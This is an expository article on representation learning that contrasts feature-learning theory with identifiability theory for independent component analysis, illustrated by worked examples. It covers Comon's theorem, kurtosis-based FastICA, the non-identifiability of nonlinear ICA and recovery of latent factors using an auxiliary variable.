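# How Feature-Learning Theory Differs from Independent Component Analysis and the Identifiability of Latent Factors

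## Two questions about a learned representation

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a family of statistical methods for recovering the separate signals behind a set of mixed measurements. In the textbook case, several people talk in a room with several microphones, each of which records a different blend of the voices. ICA estimates the individual voices from the recordings alone, assuming that the voices are statistically independent. The method always returns some set of signals, so its users need to know whether a different set would have fitted the recordings equally well. Identifiability theory is the mathematics developed to answer this question, and it now covers images, text and the neural networks that process them.

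Feature-learning theory started instead with neural networks. A neural network passes its input through layers of units, which training adjusts to reduce the error on some task. The numbers in the middle layers change during training and often come to represent something recognisable, such as an edge in a picture or the sentiment of a sentence. Feature-learning theorists try to predict from the training setup what those numbers will represent.

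The two literatures share much of their vocabulary, and in both, researchers report networks whose internal values correspond to something in the world, so readers can easily mistake a theorem from one for a theorem from the other.

### The setting and the two questions

Suppose a few numbers z = (z1, ..., zd), called latent factors, determine each observation. In *Position*, a paper on self-supervised learning, Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025) give the example of a virtual renderer that takes in an object's type, position and colour, along with the lighting, and produces a photograph. The renderer is the mixing function g, and the photograph is the observation x = g(z). The distribution of z and the function g make up the data-generating process. The researcher observes x but not z or g. A network takes x as input, and its representation h(x) is the vector it computes at whichever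 layer the researcher chooses to examine.

The first question is whether the latent factors are identifiable. Suppose two data-generating processes, one with latent factors z and mixing function g, the other with z′ and g′, satisfy the same stated assumptions and produce exactly the same distribution of x. The latent factors are identifiable up to some simple class of transformations if there must then be a transformation t in that class such that z′ = t(z). If the mixing functions are invertible, t is g followed by the inverse of g′, and the question is whether that composite has to be simple. The answer depends on the assumptions, and the question does not involve a network or a training run.

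The second question is what function h the network computes at the chosen layer when training stops, given an architecture, a data distribution, a loss L, an optimiser and initial weights θ₀. The optimiser produces a sequence of weights; for gradient descent with step size η, θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇L(θₖ). If the initial weights are random, the answer is a distribution over functions. The hidden features may also barely change during training, which theorists call lazy training. The question can be stated without latent factors, and it has an answer even for data that no tidy set of factors generated.

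### A worked example

Let z1 and z2 be independent, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, so there are four possible cases. The observations are x1 = (z1 + z2)/√2 and x2 = (z1 − z2)/√2, and the network must predict the label y = z1 + z2.

| z1 | z2 | x1 | x2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | √2 | 0 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | √2 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | −√2 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −√2 | 0 | −2 |

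Since y = √2·x1, a network that keeps x1 and discards x2 predicts the label perfectly, but it cannot recover the factors z. Half the time x1 is zero, and the network then cannot distinguish the two middle rows of the table.

The answer to the first question for these four points depends on what we assume about the factors and the mixing. With no assumption about the factors, x itself could be the latent factors, with the identity as the mixing function. Requiring the factors to be independent rules this out, because x1 and x2 are uncorrelated but not independent (whenever one is nonzero, the other is zero). If the mixing must also be linear and invertible, the only alternatives left are to swap z1 and z2, flip their signs or change their units. This result depends on the factors not being Gaussian. If nonlinear mixing is allowed, z1 and the product z1·z2 are also possible factors, because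 they too are two independent fair coins and x is a function of them.

For the second question, take a network with two linear hidden units and a linear output, trained on squared error by gradient descent with very small steps. Let the first hidden unit start as x1 and the second as c·x2, for some number c, and let both output weights start at zero. Because x2 is uncorrelated with the label, the second unit's output weight stays at zero, so c never changes. The first unit's hidden weight and output weight grow together. The difference of their squares stays at 1 while their product rises to √2, so the hidden weight ends at √2 and the output weight at 1. Training therefore ends with h(x) = (√2·x1, c·x2) and zero error for any c.

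Both factors are still recoverable from h if c started at 1, but only their sum is if c started at 0. The loss is the same in both cases, so a researcher who knows the task and the final error also needs to know the initial weights to tell which network this is. The second question is about this kind of fact.

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove a general counterpart for classifiers. They assume that the label probabilities are a softmax (the usual map from scores to probabilities) of a linear function W*z of the latent factors. The rank of W*, written n′, is the number of directions in latent space that matter for the label. If the layer has at least n′ dimensions, every optimal network has h(z) = Az + ν(z), where the linear part Az contains everything the label depends on and ν(z) can be any function that does not affect the final readout. The sum label is deterministic,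 so it falls just outside their assumptions, but the structure is the same, with one direction fixed by the task and a remainder that the loss does not constrain.

### How close is close enough

No method could recover latent factors in their original order and units, since nothing in the data records whether position comes before colour or whether left counts as negative. Identifiability results therefore always come with a class of transformations that the data cannot settle. Three of these classes recur:

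- *Linear maps*: h(x) = Az for some invertible matrix A. All the information about z is present, but any coordinate of h may blend all the factors.
- *Rigid maps*: rotations, reflections and shifts. These preserve distances, so the factors can be blended but not stretched.
- *Signed permutations*: each coordinate of h is one factor, up to its order in the list and its sign. Many authors allow a change of scale as well.

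Setting the means to zero removes shifts, and each class then contains the next. Some theorems use another class, in which each coordinate is an invertible nonlinear function of a single factor. In the worked example, x is a rigid map of z that flips the sign of z2 and then rotates by 45 degrees.

*The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) gives algorithms for two scores that correspond to these classes. The linear R² measures how well a least-squares fit predicts the true factors z from h, and equals one minus the ratio of the residual sum of squares to the total. It is 1 when some linear map turns h into z exactly. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each factor with a different coordinate of h, choosing the pairing with the largest total absolute correlation, and averages the absolute correlations over those pairs. It is 1 when each factor has a correlation of 1 or −1 with its paired coordinate.

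The full vector x separates them. Because z1 = (x1 + x2)/√2 and z2 = (x1 − x2)/√2, a linear regression recovers both factors exactly, with R² = 1. All the variables have variance 1, so the correlation of z1 with x1 equals their covariance, 1/√2. The other three pairs have the same absolute correlation, so both possible matchings average 1/√2, or about 0.71. This is the lowest score that any rotation of two uncorrelated factors can get, so it is a worse result than it sounds.

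| Representation | Linear R² | MCC (matched pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| (z1, z2) | 1 | 1 |
| (x1, x2) | 1 | 0.71 |
| x1 alone | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| z1 alone | 0.5 | 1 |

The representation in the last row has lost z2 but still gets a perfect MCC, because MCC averages only over the pairs it matched. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, found this pattern in general. When they built representations that kept m of d independent factors, R² came out near m/d while MCC stayed at 1. However, R² is the same for a linear blend as for a one-to-one match, and it ignores scale. The trained network above with c = 0.01 has R² = 1, although x2 accounts for about 0.005% of the variance in its hidden layer.

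Researchers usually choose the score to fit the claim. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026), for example, reports MCC for claims about single factors and R² for claims about a subspace. The two scores can also differ widely in trained networks. In Zhou and Klindt's synthetic experiments, where the layer had the same number of units as factors, every configuration reached near-perfect linear alignment. Only the configuration with sparse non-negative factors and non-negative outputs also converged to one factor per unit, and it did so slowly.

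Neither number means much without its setting. Joshi and colleagues show that MCC approaches 1 for an entangled representation as the true factors become more correlated, because almost any mixture of two nearly identical factors correlates strongly with each. They also found that pure noise with half as many dimensions as samples got an MCC of 0.83. Their approximation for this bias is of order √(2 log m / n) for m dimensions and n samples. It shrinks as n grows even if m/n is fixed, so a value as high as 0.83 suggests a very small sample. As an easy remedy, they suggest reporting the score of a random representation alongside that of the learned one.

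### Statistical and structural identifiability

Recent work uses "identifiable" to describe trained models as well as latent factors. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) distinguish two meanings of the term for trained models. A training problem has *statistical identifiability* if every optimal solution has the same representation, up to a stated class of transformations. It has *structural identifiability* if every optimal solution has a representation that matches the true latent factors, again up to a stated class. They also define approximate versions of both, which require a match only to within a tolerance ε. Reizinger and colleagues make much the same distinction, using the terms "relative" and "absolute".

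The structural property is stronger. If two solutions each match z up to an invertible linear map, they also match each other up to such a map, because undoing one map and applying the other takes the first solution to the second. But solutions can match each other without matching z. In the worked example, if the network has a single linear hidden unit, every solution with zero error has h(x) = c·x1 for some nonzero c. The representation is unique up to scale, yet no transformation of that one number recovers both z1 and z2. With two hidden units, even the weaker property fails, because (√2·x1, x2) and (√2·x1, 0) are both optimal and no invertible map takes one to the other.

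Nelson and colleagues trace the two meanings of identifiability to different disciplines. In mathematical statistics, a parameter is identifiable if different values give different distributions, whether or not the model is true. In econometrics, Koopmans and Reiersøl asked in 1950 whether the structure that generated the data is the only one in the model that could have generated them, which presupposes that the model contains the true structure. The slope of a straight line fitted to curved data is identifiable only in the first sense. Unlimited data would determine the slope exactly, even though the true relationship is not a straight line.

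The first question leads directly to structural identifiability. A learner that fits the distribution of x perfectly, within the assumed class of models, has in effect found a second data-generating process. If any two such processes must agree up to signed permutations, then so must the learned and true factors. This argument does not apply as it stands to a network trained to predict labels, because the network never models the distribution of x.

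When nobody knows the true factors, researchers can only compare runs with one another. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) describes the usual practice of computing an MCC between representations trained from different random initialisations. A high score is evidence that the runs are consistent, but not that they have found the true factors. It is also weaker evidence for statistical identifiability than it looks, because the definition covers every optimal solution, while a set of training runs samples only the solutions that the optimiser tends to reach. If all the runs start with small weights on x2, for example, they will agree because of that shared starting condition, which belongs to the second question.

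### What each programme takes for granted

| | Identifiability theory | Feature-learning theory |
|---|---|---|
| Given | The distribution of the observations, and assumptions about the latent factors and the mixing function; sometimes an auxiliary variable such as a time segment | Architecture, data, loss, optimiser and initial weights |
| Unknown | The latent factors z and the mixing function g | The representation h after training |
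| Idealised | Unlimited data, and a learner at the global optimum | Often the width (infinite), the step size (vanishing) or the inputs (Gaussian) |
| What would refute a claim | Two processes that meet the assumptions and give the same distribution of x, with latent factors that no transformation in the stated class connects | Training runs that meet the stated conditions and end with different features |

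The row on idealisation matters most in practice. Reizinger and colleagues, who work on identifiability themselves, write that the theory leaves out initialisation and cannot distinguish between models by how fast they converge, because it covers only the global optimum. They add that real training often stops just short of the optimum, where models with nearly the same loss can be qualitatively different.

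The two entries in the last row are therefore less symmetrical than they look. Suppose a network trained on data that satisfy every assumption of an identifiability theorem ends with a poor MCC. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the network may not have reached the optimum, but it would count against a feature-learning prediction that the network would recover the factors. Suppose instead that a network recovers the factors well on data for which no identifiability theorem holds. This doesn't contradict identifiability theory either, because other solutions fit the data equally well and this architecture and optimiser happened to favour the good one. Feature-learning theory has to explain why they did. An applied claim that the theorem holds for a particular set of photographs can also be challenged on the grounds that the photographs don't meet its assumptions. This is hard to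 test because the assumptions are mostly about variables that nobody observes.

### The word "feature"

Much of the confusion between the programmes comes from the word "feature". *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), which argues for causal language in interpretability research, collects the word's meanings in that field. It can mean a single neuron, a direction in the space of activations, a node in a circuit, or an element of the dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder (a wide auxiliary network that rebuilds activations from a few active units). All of these are inside a model. Causal representation learning, a close relative of nonlinear ICA, instead studies the variables that generated the data, which are outside any model. Writers on ICA have nonetheless long called the recovery of such variables "feature extraction", and in everyday machine learning a feature is a column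 of the input.

All of these meanings of "feature" appear in the worked example. The input column x1 is a feature in the everyday sense, and the hidden unit that computes √2·x1 is a feature in the interpretability sense. That unit's output equals z1 + z2, which is a function of the latent factors but not one of them. If a paper said the network had "learned the underlying feature", the claim could be true or false depending on which sense of "feature" was meant.

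From here on, a *latent factor* is a variable in the process that generated the data. A *feature* is a function of the input that a trained network computes, or a direction in its activation space. Whether a given feature matches a latent factor must be tested empirically or, in some cases, proved.

Which latent factors count as "true" also depends on the level of description someone chose. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit that an observer describes by its temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Two physical laws relate the four quantities, so only two of them can vary freely, and a list of temperature and current alone would be just as correct. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues discuss reading the assumed data-generating process as a precise statement of which variables interest the researcher, with no claim that those variables are privileged in nature.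 The theorems still hold under that reading. In the coin example, the initial assumption of independence singles out z over x.

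## How linear independent component analysis recovers sources

Linear ICA models the observed data as x = Az, where z holds d independent latent factors, which the ICA literature calls sources, and the mixing function is an invertible d × d matrix A. The method first uses the variances and correlations of x to reduce the unknown matrix to an unknown rotation. It then finds the rotation using information that correlations don't capture, usually the shape of the sources' distributions.

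### Whitening leaves a rotation

Linear independent component analysis usually starts by subtracting the mean from the data and then whitening them, which means applying a linear map that makes the coordinates uncorrelated with variance 1. If the centered data x have covariance matrix EDEᵀ, with eigenvectors in E and eigenvalues on the diagonal of D, then x̃ = ED^(−1/2)Eᵀx is white.

Since the units of the sources are arbitrary, we can give each source variance 1. The whitened data are then x̃ = Qz for some matrix Q. Their covariance, QQᵀ, is the identity, so Q must be orthogonal, meaning a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000) point out in *Independent component analysis* that this cuts the number of unknowns from d² to d(d − 1)/2. With two sources, only one angle remains to estimate.

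Correlations cannot determine that angle, because every rotation of x̃ is also white. Principal component analysis looks for uncorrelated directions of large variance, so it cannot separate sources in general.

If the sources are Gaussian, the rest of the distribution doesn't help determine Q either. The density of a white Gaussian vector is proportional to exp(−‖z‖²/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotating the vector leaves the density unchanged, and the rotated coordinates are still independent, so no algorithm could find Q from any number of independent samples. Hyvärinen and Oja suspect that this is the main reason ICA was developed so late, since most of classical statistics assumed Gaussian variables.

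### Comon's theorem

Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, showed that Gaussian sources are the only obstacle to recovering the sources. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, proves a version that compares two descriptions of the same x, x = Az + μ and x = A′z′ + μ′, each with an invertible matrix and independent, non-constant sources. If at most one component of z is Gaussian, then z and z′ contain the same sources, up to their order, scale (including sign) and an additive shift.

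Fixing the means at 0 and the variances at 1 leaves only the order and signs of the sources undetermined, so they are recovered up to a signed permutation. Two sources have eight equivalent solutions. Recovery still works if one of the d sources is Gaussian, because the other d − 1 directions are already fixed and only one direction is perpendicular to all of them.

The proof rests on a theorem that Darmois and Skitovich published independently in 1953. If two weighted sums of the same independent variables u1, ..., uN are independent of each other, then every variable with a nonzero weight in both sums is Gaussian or constant. Pavan and Miranda (2018), in *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation*, recount that engineers had working separation methods in the 1980s but did not know why they worked until Comon applied this theorem.

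The two-source case has a short proof by second derivatives, a method that both *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation* and *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) use. Let z1 and z2 be white sources and rotate them by θ:

y1 = cos θ·z1 + sin θ·z2
y2 = −sin θ·z1 + cos θ·z2

The characteristic function of a variable u is E[exp(isu)], and it determines the distribution of u. Let ψ1 and ψ2 be the logarithms of the characteristic functions of z1 and z2 near zero. Because z1 and z2 are independent, the logarithm of the joint characteristic function of y1 and y2 is

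ψ1(s cos θ − t sin θ) + ψ2(s sin θ + t cos θ).

If y1 and y2 are also independent, this expression must equal a function of s plus a function of t, so differentiating it once in s and once in t gives zero:

sin θ cos θ · [ψ2″(s sin θ + t cos θ) − ψ1″(s cos θ − t sin θ)] = 0.

Unless θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, the bracket must be zero. Its two arguments vary independently, so ψ1″ and ψ2″ must equal the same constant, which makes ψ1 and ψ2 quadratic. Only Gaussian variables (and constants) have a quadratic ψ. So if either source is non-Gaussian, θ must be a multiple of 90 degrees, and y1 and y2 are the original sources up to order and sign.

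The argument extends to d sources by considering one pair of outputs at a time. By the Darmois-Skitovich theorem, a source that contributes to two independent outputs must be Gaussian. An orthogonal matrix cannot have exactly one column with several nonzero entries, so separation can fail only if at least two sources are Gaussian. Pavan and Miranda note that it is therefore enough to make the outputs pairwise independent.

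### Finding the angle for two coins

The theorem guarantees that the right rotation can be distinguished from the others but doesn't give a way to find it. In the coin example from the previous section, the observations x1 = (z1 + z2)/√2 and x2 = (z1 − z2)/√2 are already white, so only the rotation angle remains to be found.

One way to find it is to measure how far each projection of the data is from Gaussian. For a variable y with mean 0 and variance 1, the excess kurtosis is E[y⁴] − 3, which is zero for a Gaussian. Let y = cos θ·z1 + sin θ·z2. Since z1² = z2² = 1 and the odd moments vanish,

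E[y⁴] = cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ + 6 cos²θ sin²θ.

Writing 3 as 3(cos²θ + sin²θ)² and subtracting it gives

excess kurtosis = −2(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ).

The excess kurtosis of y is −2 when y is one of the sources, and it rises to −1.25 at 30 degrees from a source and −1 at 45 degrees. The observation x1 is at 45 degrees. It is ±√2 half the time and 0 otherwise, so its fourth moment is 2 and its excess kurtosis is 2 − 3 = −1, as expected. Across all directions in the plane of x1 and x2, the absolute value of the excess kurtosis has four peaks, at z1, −z1, z2 and −z2.

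The same method works for other distributions. Forré shows that the excess kurtosis of a unit-length combination of independent white sources is Σ wⱼ⁴ kurt(zⱼ), where wⱼ is the weight on source j. Its absolute value is largest when all the weight is on the source with the largest absolute kurtosis. One can then look for the next source among the directions perpendicular to the first.

### Contrast functions

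A contrast function is any score of the outputs that is best when the outputs are the true sources. Absolute kurtosis is the simplest, but it has two weaknesses.

First, a non-Gaussian variable can have zero excess kurtosis. Forré's example, scaled to variance 1, takes the values ±√3 with probability 1/6 each and 0 otherwise. Two such sources are identifiable by Comon's theorem, but every projection of them has zero excess kurtosis, so a score based on kurtosis is the same in every direction. The sixth moment could be used to find them, since at angle θ from one source it is 15 − 6(cos⁶θ + sin⁶θ), which is 9 at a source and 13.5 at 45 degrees, against 15 for a Gaussian. Sources can therefore be identifiable even when a particular algorithm cannot recover them.

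The second weakness is sensitivity to outliers. In a sample of 1,000 values, a single value of 10 adds 10 to the estimated fourth moment, far more than the difference of 1 between the best and worst angles for the coins. Hyvärinen and Oja recommend functions that grow more slowly, such as G(u) = log cosh u, for which the same outlier adds less than 0.01 to the estimated mean. The score is then the squared difference between E[G(y)] and its value for a standard Gaussian.

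They justify such scores as approximations to negentropy. The negentropy of a variable y is the entropy of a Gaussian with the same variance minus the entropy of y. A Gaussian has the largest entropy of any variable with a given variance, so negentropy is zero only for a Gaussian. The mutual information between white outputs, a measure of dependence that is zero only when they are independent, equals a constant minus the sum of their negentropies. Making the outputs as non-Gaussian as possible is therefore the same as making them as independent as possible.

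Maximum likelihood gives another contrast. The user assumes a density pⱼ for each source and chooses the unmixing matrix W, with rows wⱼ, to maximise log|det W| + Σ E[log pⱼ(wⱼ·x)]. According to Hyvärinen and Oja, the densities need only be roughly right. Knowing whether each source has positive or negative excess kurtosis is enough, but getting that wrong ruins the estimate. *Independent component analysis via nonparametric maximum likelihood estimation* (2012) instead estimates the densities from the data, constraining their logarithms to be concave. Its theory shows that W can still be recovered when the true log-densities are not concave.

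### The FastICA update

FastICA, an algorithm by Hyvärinen, looks for a unit vector w that makes E[G(w·x̃)] as large or as small as possible. At such a point, the vector E[x̃G′(w·x̃)] is parallel to w. Solving this condition by Newton's method, with the approximation E[x̃x̃ᵀG″(w·x̃)] ≈ E[G″(w·x̃)]·I, gives the update

w ← E[x̃G′(w·x̃)] − E[G″(w·x̃)]·w, followed by w ← w/‖w‖.

In practice the expectations are sample averages. For G = log cosh, G′ is tanh. The user starts from a random w and repeats the update until w stops changing, apart from its sign. To find further sources, the user subtracts each new w's projections onto the vectors already found.

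This can be fast, as in the coin example. With G(u) = u⁴/4, which corresponds to kurtosis, the update is w ← E[x̃(w·x̃)³] − 3w. In terms of the sources, w = (cos θ, sin θ) becomes −2(cos³θ, sin³θ) before rescaling. Each step therefore replaces tan θ with tan³θ, ignoring the sign of w. If w starts 30 degrees from z1, it is 10.9 degrees away after one step, 0.41 degrees after two, and about 0.00002 degrees after three.

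An iteration that starts at exactly 45 degrees stays there, because tan 45° = 1. This is the direction of x1, so a user who started with the first observed coordinate would get the same coordinate back, which is the worst point of the contrast. A random start avoids this almost surely.

### Using time instead of shape

The argument that Gaussian sources cannot be separated applies to samples drawn independently from a single distribution. Recordings are usually ordered in time, and this order can provide the information needed to separate the sources.

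Suppose z1 and z2 are Gaussian time series that are uncorrelated with each other at every time lag, and the mixing stays constant. Whitening again gives x̃(t) = Qz(t). The covariance between x̃(t) and x̃(t − 1) is QRQᵀ, where R is a diagonal matrix holding each source's correlation with its own previous value. The columns of Q are eigenvectors of this matrix, and they are unique up to sign if the diagonal entries of R all differ.

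For example, suppose the sources have autocorrelations of 0.9 and 0.1 and are mixed as in the coin example. The lagged covariance matrix of x1 and x2 then has 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.4 off it. Projecting onto its eigenvectors, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, recovers z1 and z2. If both autocorrelations were 0.9, the matrix would be 0.9 times the identity, and every direction would be an eigenvector.

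Changes in variance can identify the rotation in much the same way. Suppose z1 has variance 1.5 in the first half of a recording and 0.5 in the second, while z2 does the opposite. Over the whole recording both have variance 1, so whitening still leaves a rotation. But within the first half, the covariance is Q·diag(1.5, 0.5)·Qᵀ, and its eigenvectors again give Q. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Principled Disentanglement in Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka, 2023) offers the intuition that requiring independence in every segment imposes many more constraints than requiring it once. Both methods fail when the sources share the same time course, just as the kurtosis method fails when the sources are Gaussian.

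### What ICA returns when the model is false

Comon defined ICA as the search for the linear transformation that minimises the dependence between the outputs. That search makes sense for almost any data, whether or not independent sources produced them. Similarly, Forré notes that maximum likelihood chooses the model distribution closest to the true one in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which may still be far from it. Hyvärinen and Oja describe running ICA on data that violate the model as projection pursuit, an older technique for finding "interesting" (meaning non-Gaussian) views of a dataset.

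Some violations of the model's assumptions are mild. Real sensors, for instance, add noise e, so that x = Az + e. If e is Gaussian, a coin-flip source measured with noise can give the same distribution of x as a source that is itself a coin flip plus Gaussian noise, measured exactly. Forré proves that this ambiguity disappears if the sources contain no independent Gaussian part. The sources are then identifiable up to order, scale and shift whatever the noise covariance, although ordinary whitening no longer reduces the mixing to a rotation.

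Dependence between the sources is a more serious problem. Suppose the whitened data are at the origin with probability 0.6 and at each of (±√5, 0) and (0, ±√5) with probability 0.1. The excess kurtosis is 2 along the axes and −0.5 along the diagonals, so a kurtosis search will settle on the axes. The two coordinates are not independent, since whenever one is nonzero the other is zero. No other rotation makes them independent. At 45 degrees, one output is zero exactly when the other is, and at any other angle the value of one output determines the other. The data have no independent linear components, but the algorithm converges as cleanly as it does on the coins.

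Users therefore need to check more than whether the algorithm converged. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar (2011), in *Testing in unsupervised learning (ICA, really), with applications to brain imaging*, complained that ICA theory dealt almost entirely with estimation, and proposed tests based on whether components recur across datasets. A common check on a single dataset is to draw new samples from it with replacement, run the algorithm on each, and match the components by absolute correlation. Rerunning the algorithm on the same sample from different starting vectors shows separately whether the search is reliable.

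Resampling can expose Gaussian sources, because their estimated directions vary from run to run. It is a weaker check than fresh data, since every resample shares the chance patterns of the original sample. It also wouldn't catch the failure in the five-point example, where every run finds the same axes. Catching that requires a test of whether the outputs are independent. Whitening has already made their correlation zero, so the test needs a nonlinear statistic such as E[y1²y2²], which would be 1 for independent outputs of variance 1 but is 0 in the five-point example.

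Data that pass both checks may still have come from a different process. As the previous section noted, the coin data could also be a nonlinear mixture of z1 and z1·z2. In that case, linear ICA would still return z1 and z2, which are stable and exactly independent, but z2 would not be a true factor.

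## Why nonlinear mixing needs more than independence

Linear ICA succeeds because rotating independent non-Gaussian sources makes them dependent, so only the right rotation gives independent outputs. A nonlinear function can mix independent factors and still give exactly independent outputs, whatever the factors' distributions. Recovering the factors from a nonlinear mixture therefore requires further information about the factors, the mixing function or how the data were collected.

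### Blending two factors without making them dependent

Let z1 and z2 be independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Write Φ for the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian, which turns a standard Gaussian variable into a uniform one. Its inverse turns a uniform variable into a Gaussian one. The blend takes three steps:

1. Set a1 = Φ⁻¹(z1) and a2 = Φ⁻¹(z2), which are independent standard Gaussians.
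2. Rotate them by 45 degrees, to b1 = (a1 − a2)/√2 and b2 = (a1 + a2)/√2. These are also independent standard Gaussians, because rotation leaves a white Gaussian density unchanged.
3. Set z1′ = Φ(b1) and z2′ = Φ(b2), which are again independent and uniform.

The point (0.9, 0.5) goes to (1.28, 0), then to (0.91, 0.91), and ends at about (0.82, 0.82). Each new coordinate depends on both of the old ones.

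Let T be the whole map, and let z′ = T(z). If x = g(z), then x is also g′(z′), where g′ undoes T and then applies g. Both z and z′ have independent uniform factors, both g and g′ are invertible, and both descriptions give the same distribution of x, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Comon's theorem doesn't rule this out, even though uniform factors are non-Gaussian, because it covers only linear maps. A nonlinear map can transform each factor separately to make it Gaussian before rotating them. The same steps work for any continuous independent factors if their cumulative distribution functions replace the uniform one.

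This blend is fairly mild. Each true factor has an absolute correlation of 0.69 with each false one, so the MCC is 0.69, while a linear regression of the true factors on the false ones gets an R² of about 0.95. But Step 2 can instead rotate each point by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin, which still leaves the Gaussian density unchanged. If the angle grows quickly enough with distance, R² gets arbitrarily close to zero.

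Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved the general result in 1999, building on a construction that Darmois published in 1952. As Hyvärinen and colleagues state it, any random vector x has a transformation that makes its components independent and uniform, and the first output can be a function of x1 alone. The construction for two variables is

z1′ = P(X1 ≤ x1), z2′ = P(X2 ≤ x2 | X1 = x1).

Whatever value x1 takes, the second output is uniform, so it contains no information about x1. If x1 = z1 + z2 and x2 = z2, with uniform factors again, then z = (0.2, 0.6) gives the observation (0.8, 0.6). The first output is 0.32, the probability that the sum is at most 0.8. Given a sum of 0.8, z2 is uniform between 0 and 0.8, so the second output is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The construction has made the sum a "factor" only because it started with x1, and starting with x2 would have made x2 one instead.

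Looking for the most non-Gaussian outputs, as in the linear case, doesn't solve this problem. Hyvärinen points out in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* that a function of x1 alone can be given any distribution, so the false factor can be as non-Gaussian as the user wants.

### Disentanglement without a guarantee

In the late 2010s, many machine-learning researchers nonetheless tried to learn separate factors from unlabelled images, which they called disentanglement. Most of them used the variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks trained together. The decoder maps latent variables to data, and the encoder estimates which latent values produced a given observation. The usual VAE assumes white Gaussian latent variables, so step 2 above alone produces an alternative solution. Variants such as β-VAE and β-TC-VAE add weights or penalties that encourage independent latents, but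 these don't rule out the blended factors, which are also independent.

Locatello and colleagues (2019) brought this point to a wide audience in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They proved a variation on the older construction, in which, for any independent factors with a density, infinitely many invertible maps preserve the factors' joint distribution while making every output depend on every input. They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. According to Hyvärinen and colleagues, the results varied substantially across hyperparameters and random seeds.

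The theorem covers any method that relies only on the fit to x and the independence of the latents. Particular networks could still have favoured the true factors for reasons outside the theorem, but the ones in the experiment didn't do so reliably.

### What an auxiliary variable adds

The counterexample assumes that all the data come from one distribution. Suppose the researcher also observes an auxiliary variable u, such as the segment of a recording that each sample comes from. The factors are independent given u, but their distributions change with u. The mixing function stays the same.

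If the Gaussian coordinates a1 and a2 have the changing variances from the linear example (1.5 and 0.5 in the first segment, then the reverse), the rotated coordinates b1 and b2 have covariance 0.5 in the first segment and −0.5 in the second. They are uncorrelated over the whole recording but dependent within each segment, so requiring independence within each segment now rules out this rotation.

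Darmois's construction would give a different false solution for each segment, but a single unmixing function has to work in all of them. The identifiability proof shows how many segments are enough.

### Cancelling the Jacobian

Let f be the inverse of the mixing function g, so that z = f(x), and let J(x) be the Jacobian of f, its matrix of partial derivatives. The change-of-variables formula gives

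log p(x | u) = log|det J(x)| + Σᵢ log pᵢ(zᵢ | u).

The Jacobian term is what makes nonlinear mixing hard, since it can be almost any function of x. But it doesn't depend on u.

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, assume that each factor follows an exponential family:

log pᵢ(zᵢ | u) = log Qᵢ(zᵢ) + Σⱼ λᵢⱼ(u)·Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) − log Zᵢ(u).

Here Tᵢ₁, ..., Tᵢₖ are k fixed functions of the factor, called sufficient statistics, and their weights λᵢⱼ(u) depend on u. The term Zᵢ(u) makes the density integrate to 1. A Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ²(u) has one statistic, z², with weight −1/(2σ²(u)). If the mean also changes with u, the statistics are z and z².

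Choose a reference value u₀ and subtract its log-density from that of another value uₗ. The Jacobian and the Qᵢ terms cancel, which leaves

log p(x | uₗ) − log p(x | u₀) = Σᵢⱼ [λᵢⱼ(uₗ) − λᵢⱼ(u₀)]·Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) + constant.

The left side depends only on the distribution of the observed data. A rival model with factors z′ and statistics T′ that fits equally well must therefore give the same difference. With d factors there are dk statistics, so take dk values of u besides the reference. Put the changes in λ into the columns of a dk × dk matrix L, with L′ for the rival model. Stacking the equations gives

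LᵀT(z) = L′ᵀT′(z′) + b,

where b is a constant vector. If L is invertible, then T(z) = A·T′(z′) + c for a constant matrix A and vector c. An arbitrary nonlinear ambiguity has become a linear one between statistics.

This takes dk + 1 values of u, which Khemakhem and colleagues write as nk + 1, where n is the number of factors. The variability condition is that L is invertible, and having enough distinct values doesn't guarantee it. Their full theorem also allows noise with a known distribution and more observed variables than factors. It doesn't cover discrete observations. The published version claimed it did, but the authors later found an error in the proof and withdrew the claim.

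For two Gaussian factors with changing variances, three segments are enough:

| Segment | Variance of z1 | Variance of z2 | Log-density minus that of segment 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.35 − z1²/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 − z2²/2 |

A researcher who knew the variances could compute z1² and z2² from the densities of x. If instead both factors had variance 0.5 in segment 1 and 2 in segment 2, both differences would depend only on z1² + z2², and L would be singular. Rotating the two factors would then leave them independent in every segment.

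### From statistics to single factors

The matrix A can still blend the statistics of different factors. When does it have to be a permutation?

In the example, suppose the rival model also uses squares, so that z1² = A₁₁z1′² + A₁₂z2′² + c₁. The gradient of the left side is zero along the whole line z1 = 0. If A₁₁ and A₁₂ were both nonzero, the gradient of the right side would be zero only at the point z′ = 0. A smooth change of variables with a smooth inverse maps the zero-gradient points of one side one-to-one onto those of the other, so it can't map a line to a single point. One of the two coefficients is therefore zero, and z1 corresponds to a single rival factor.

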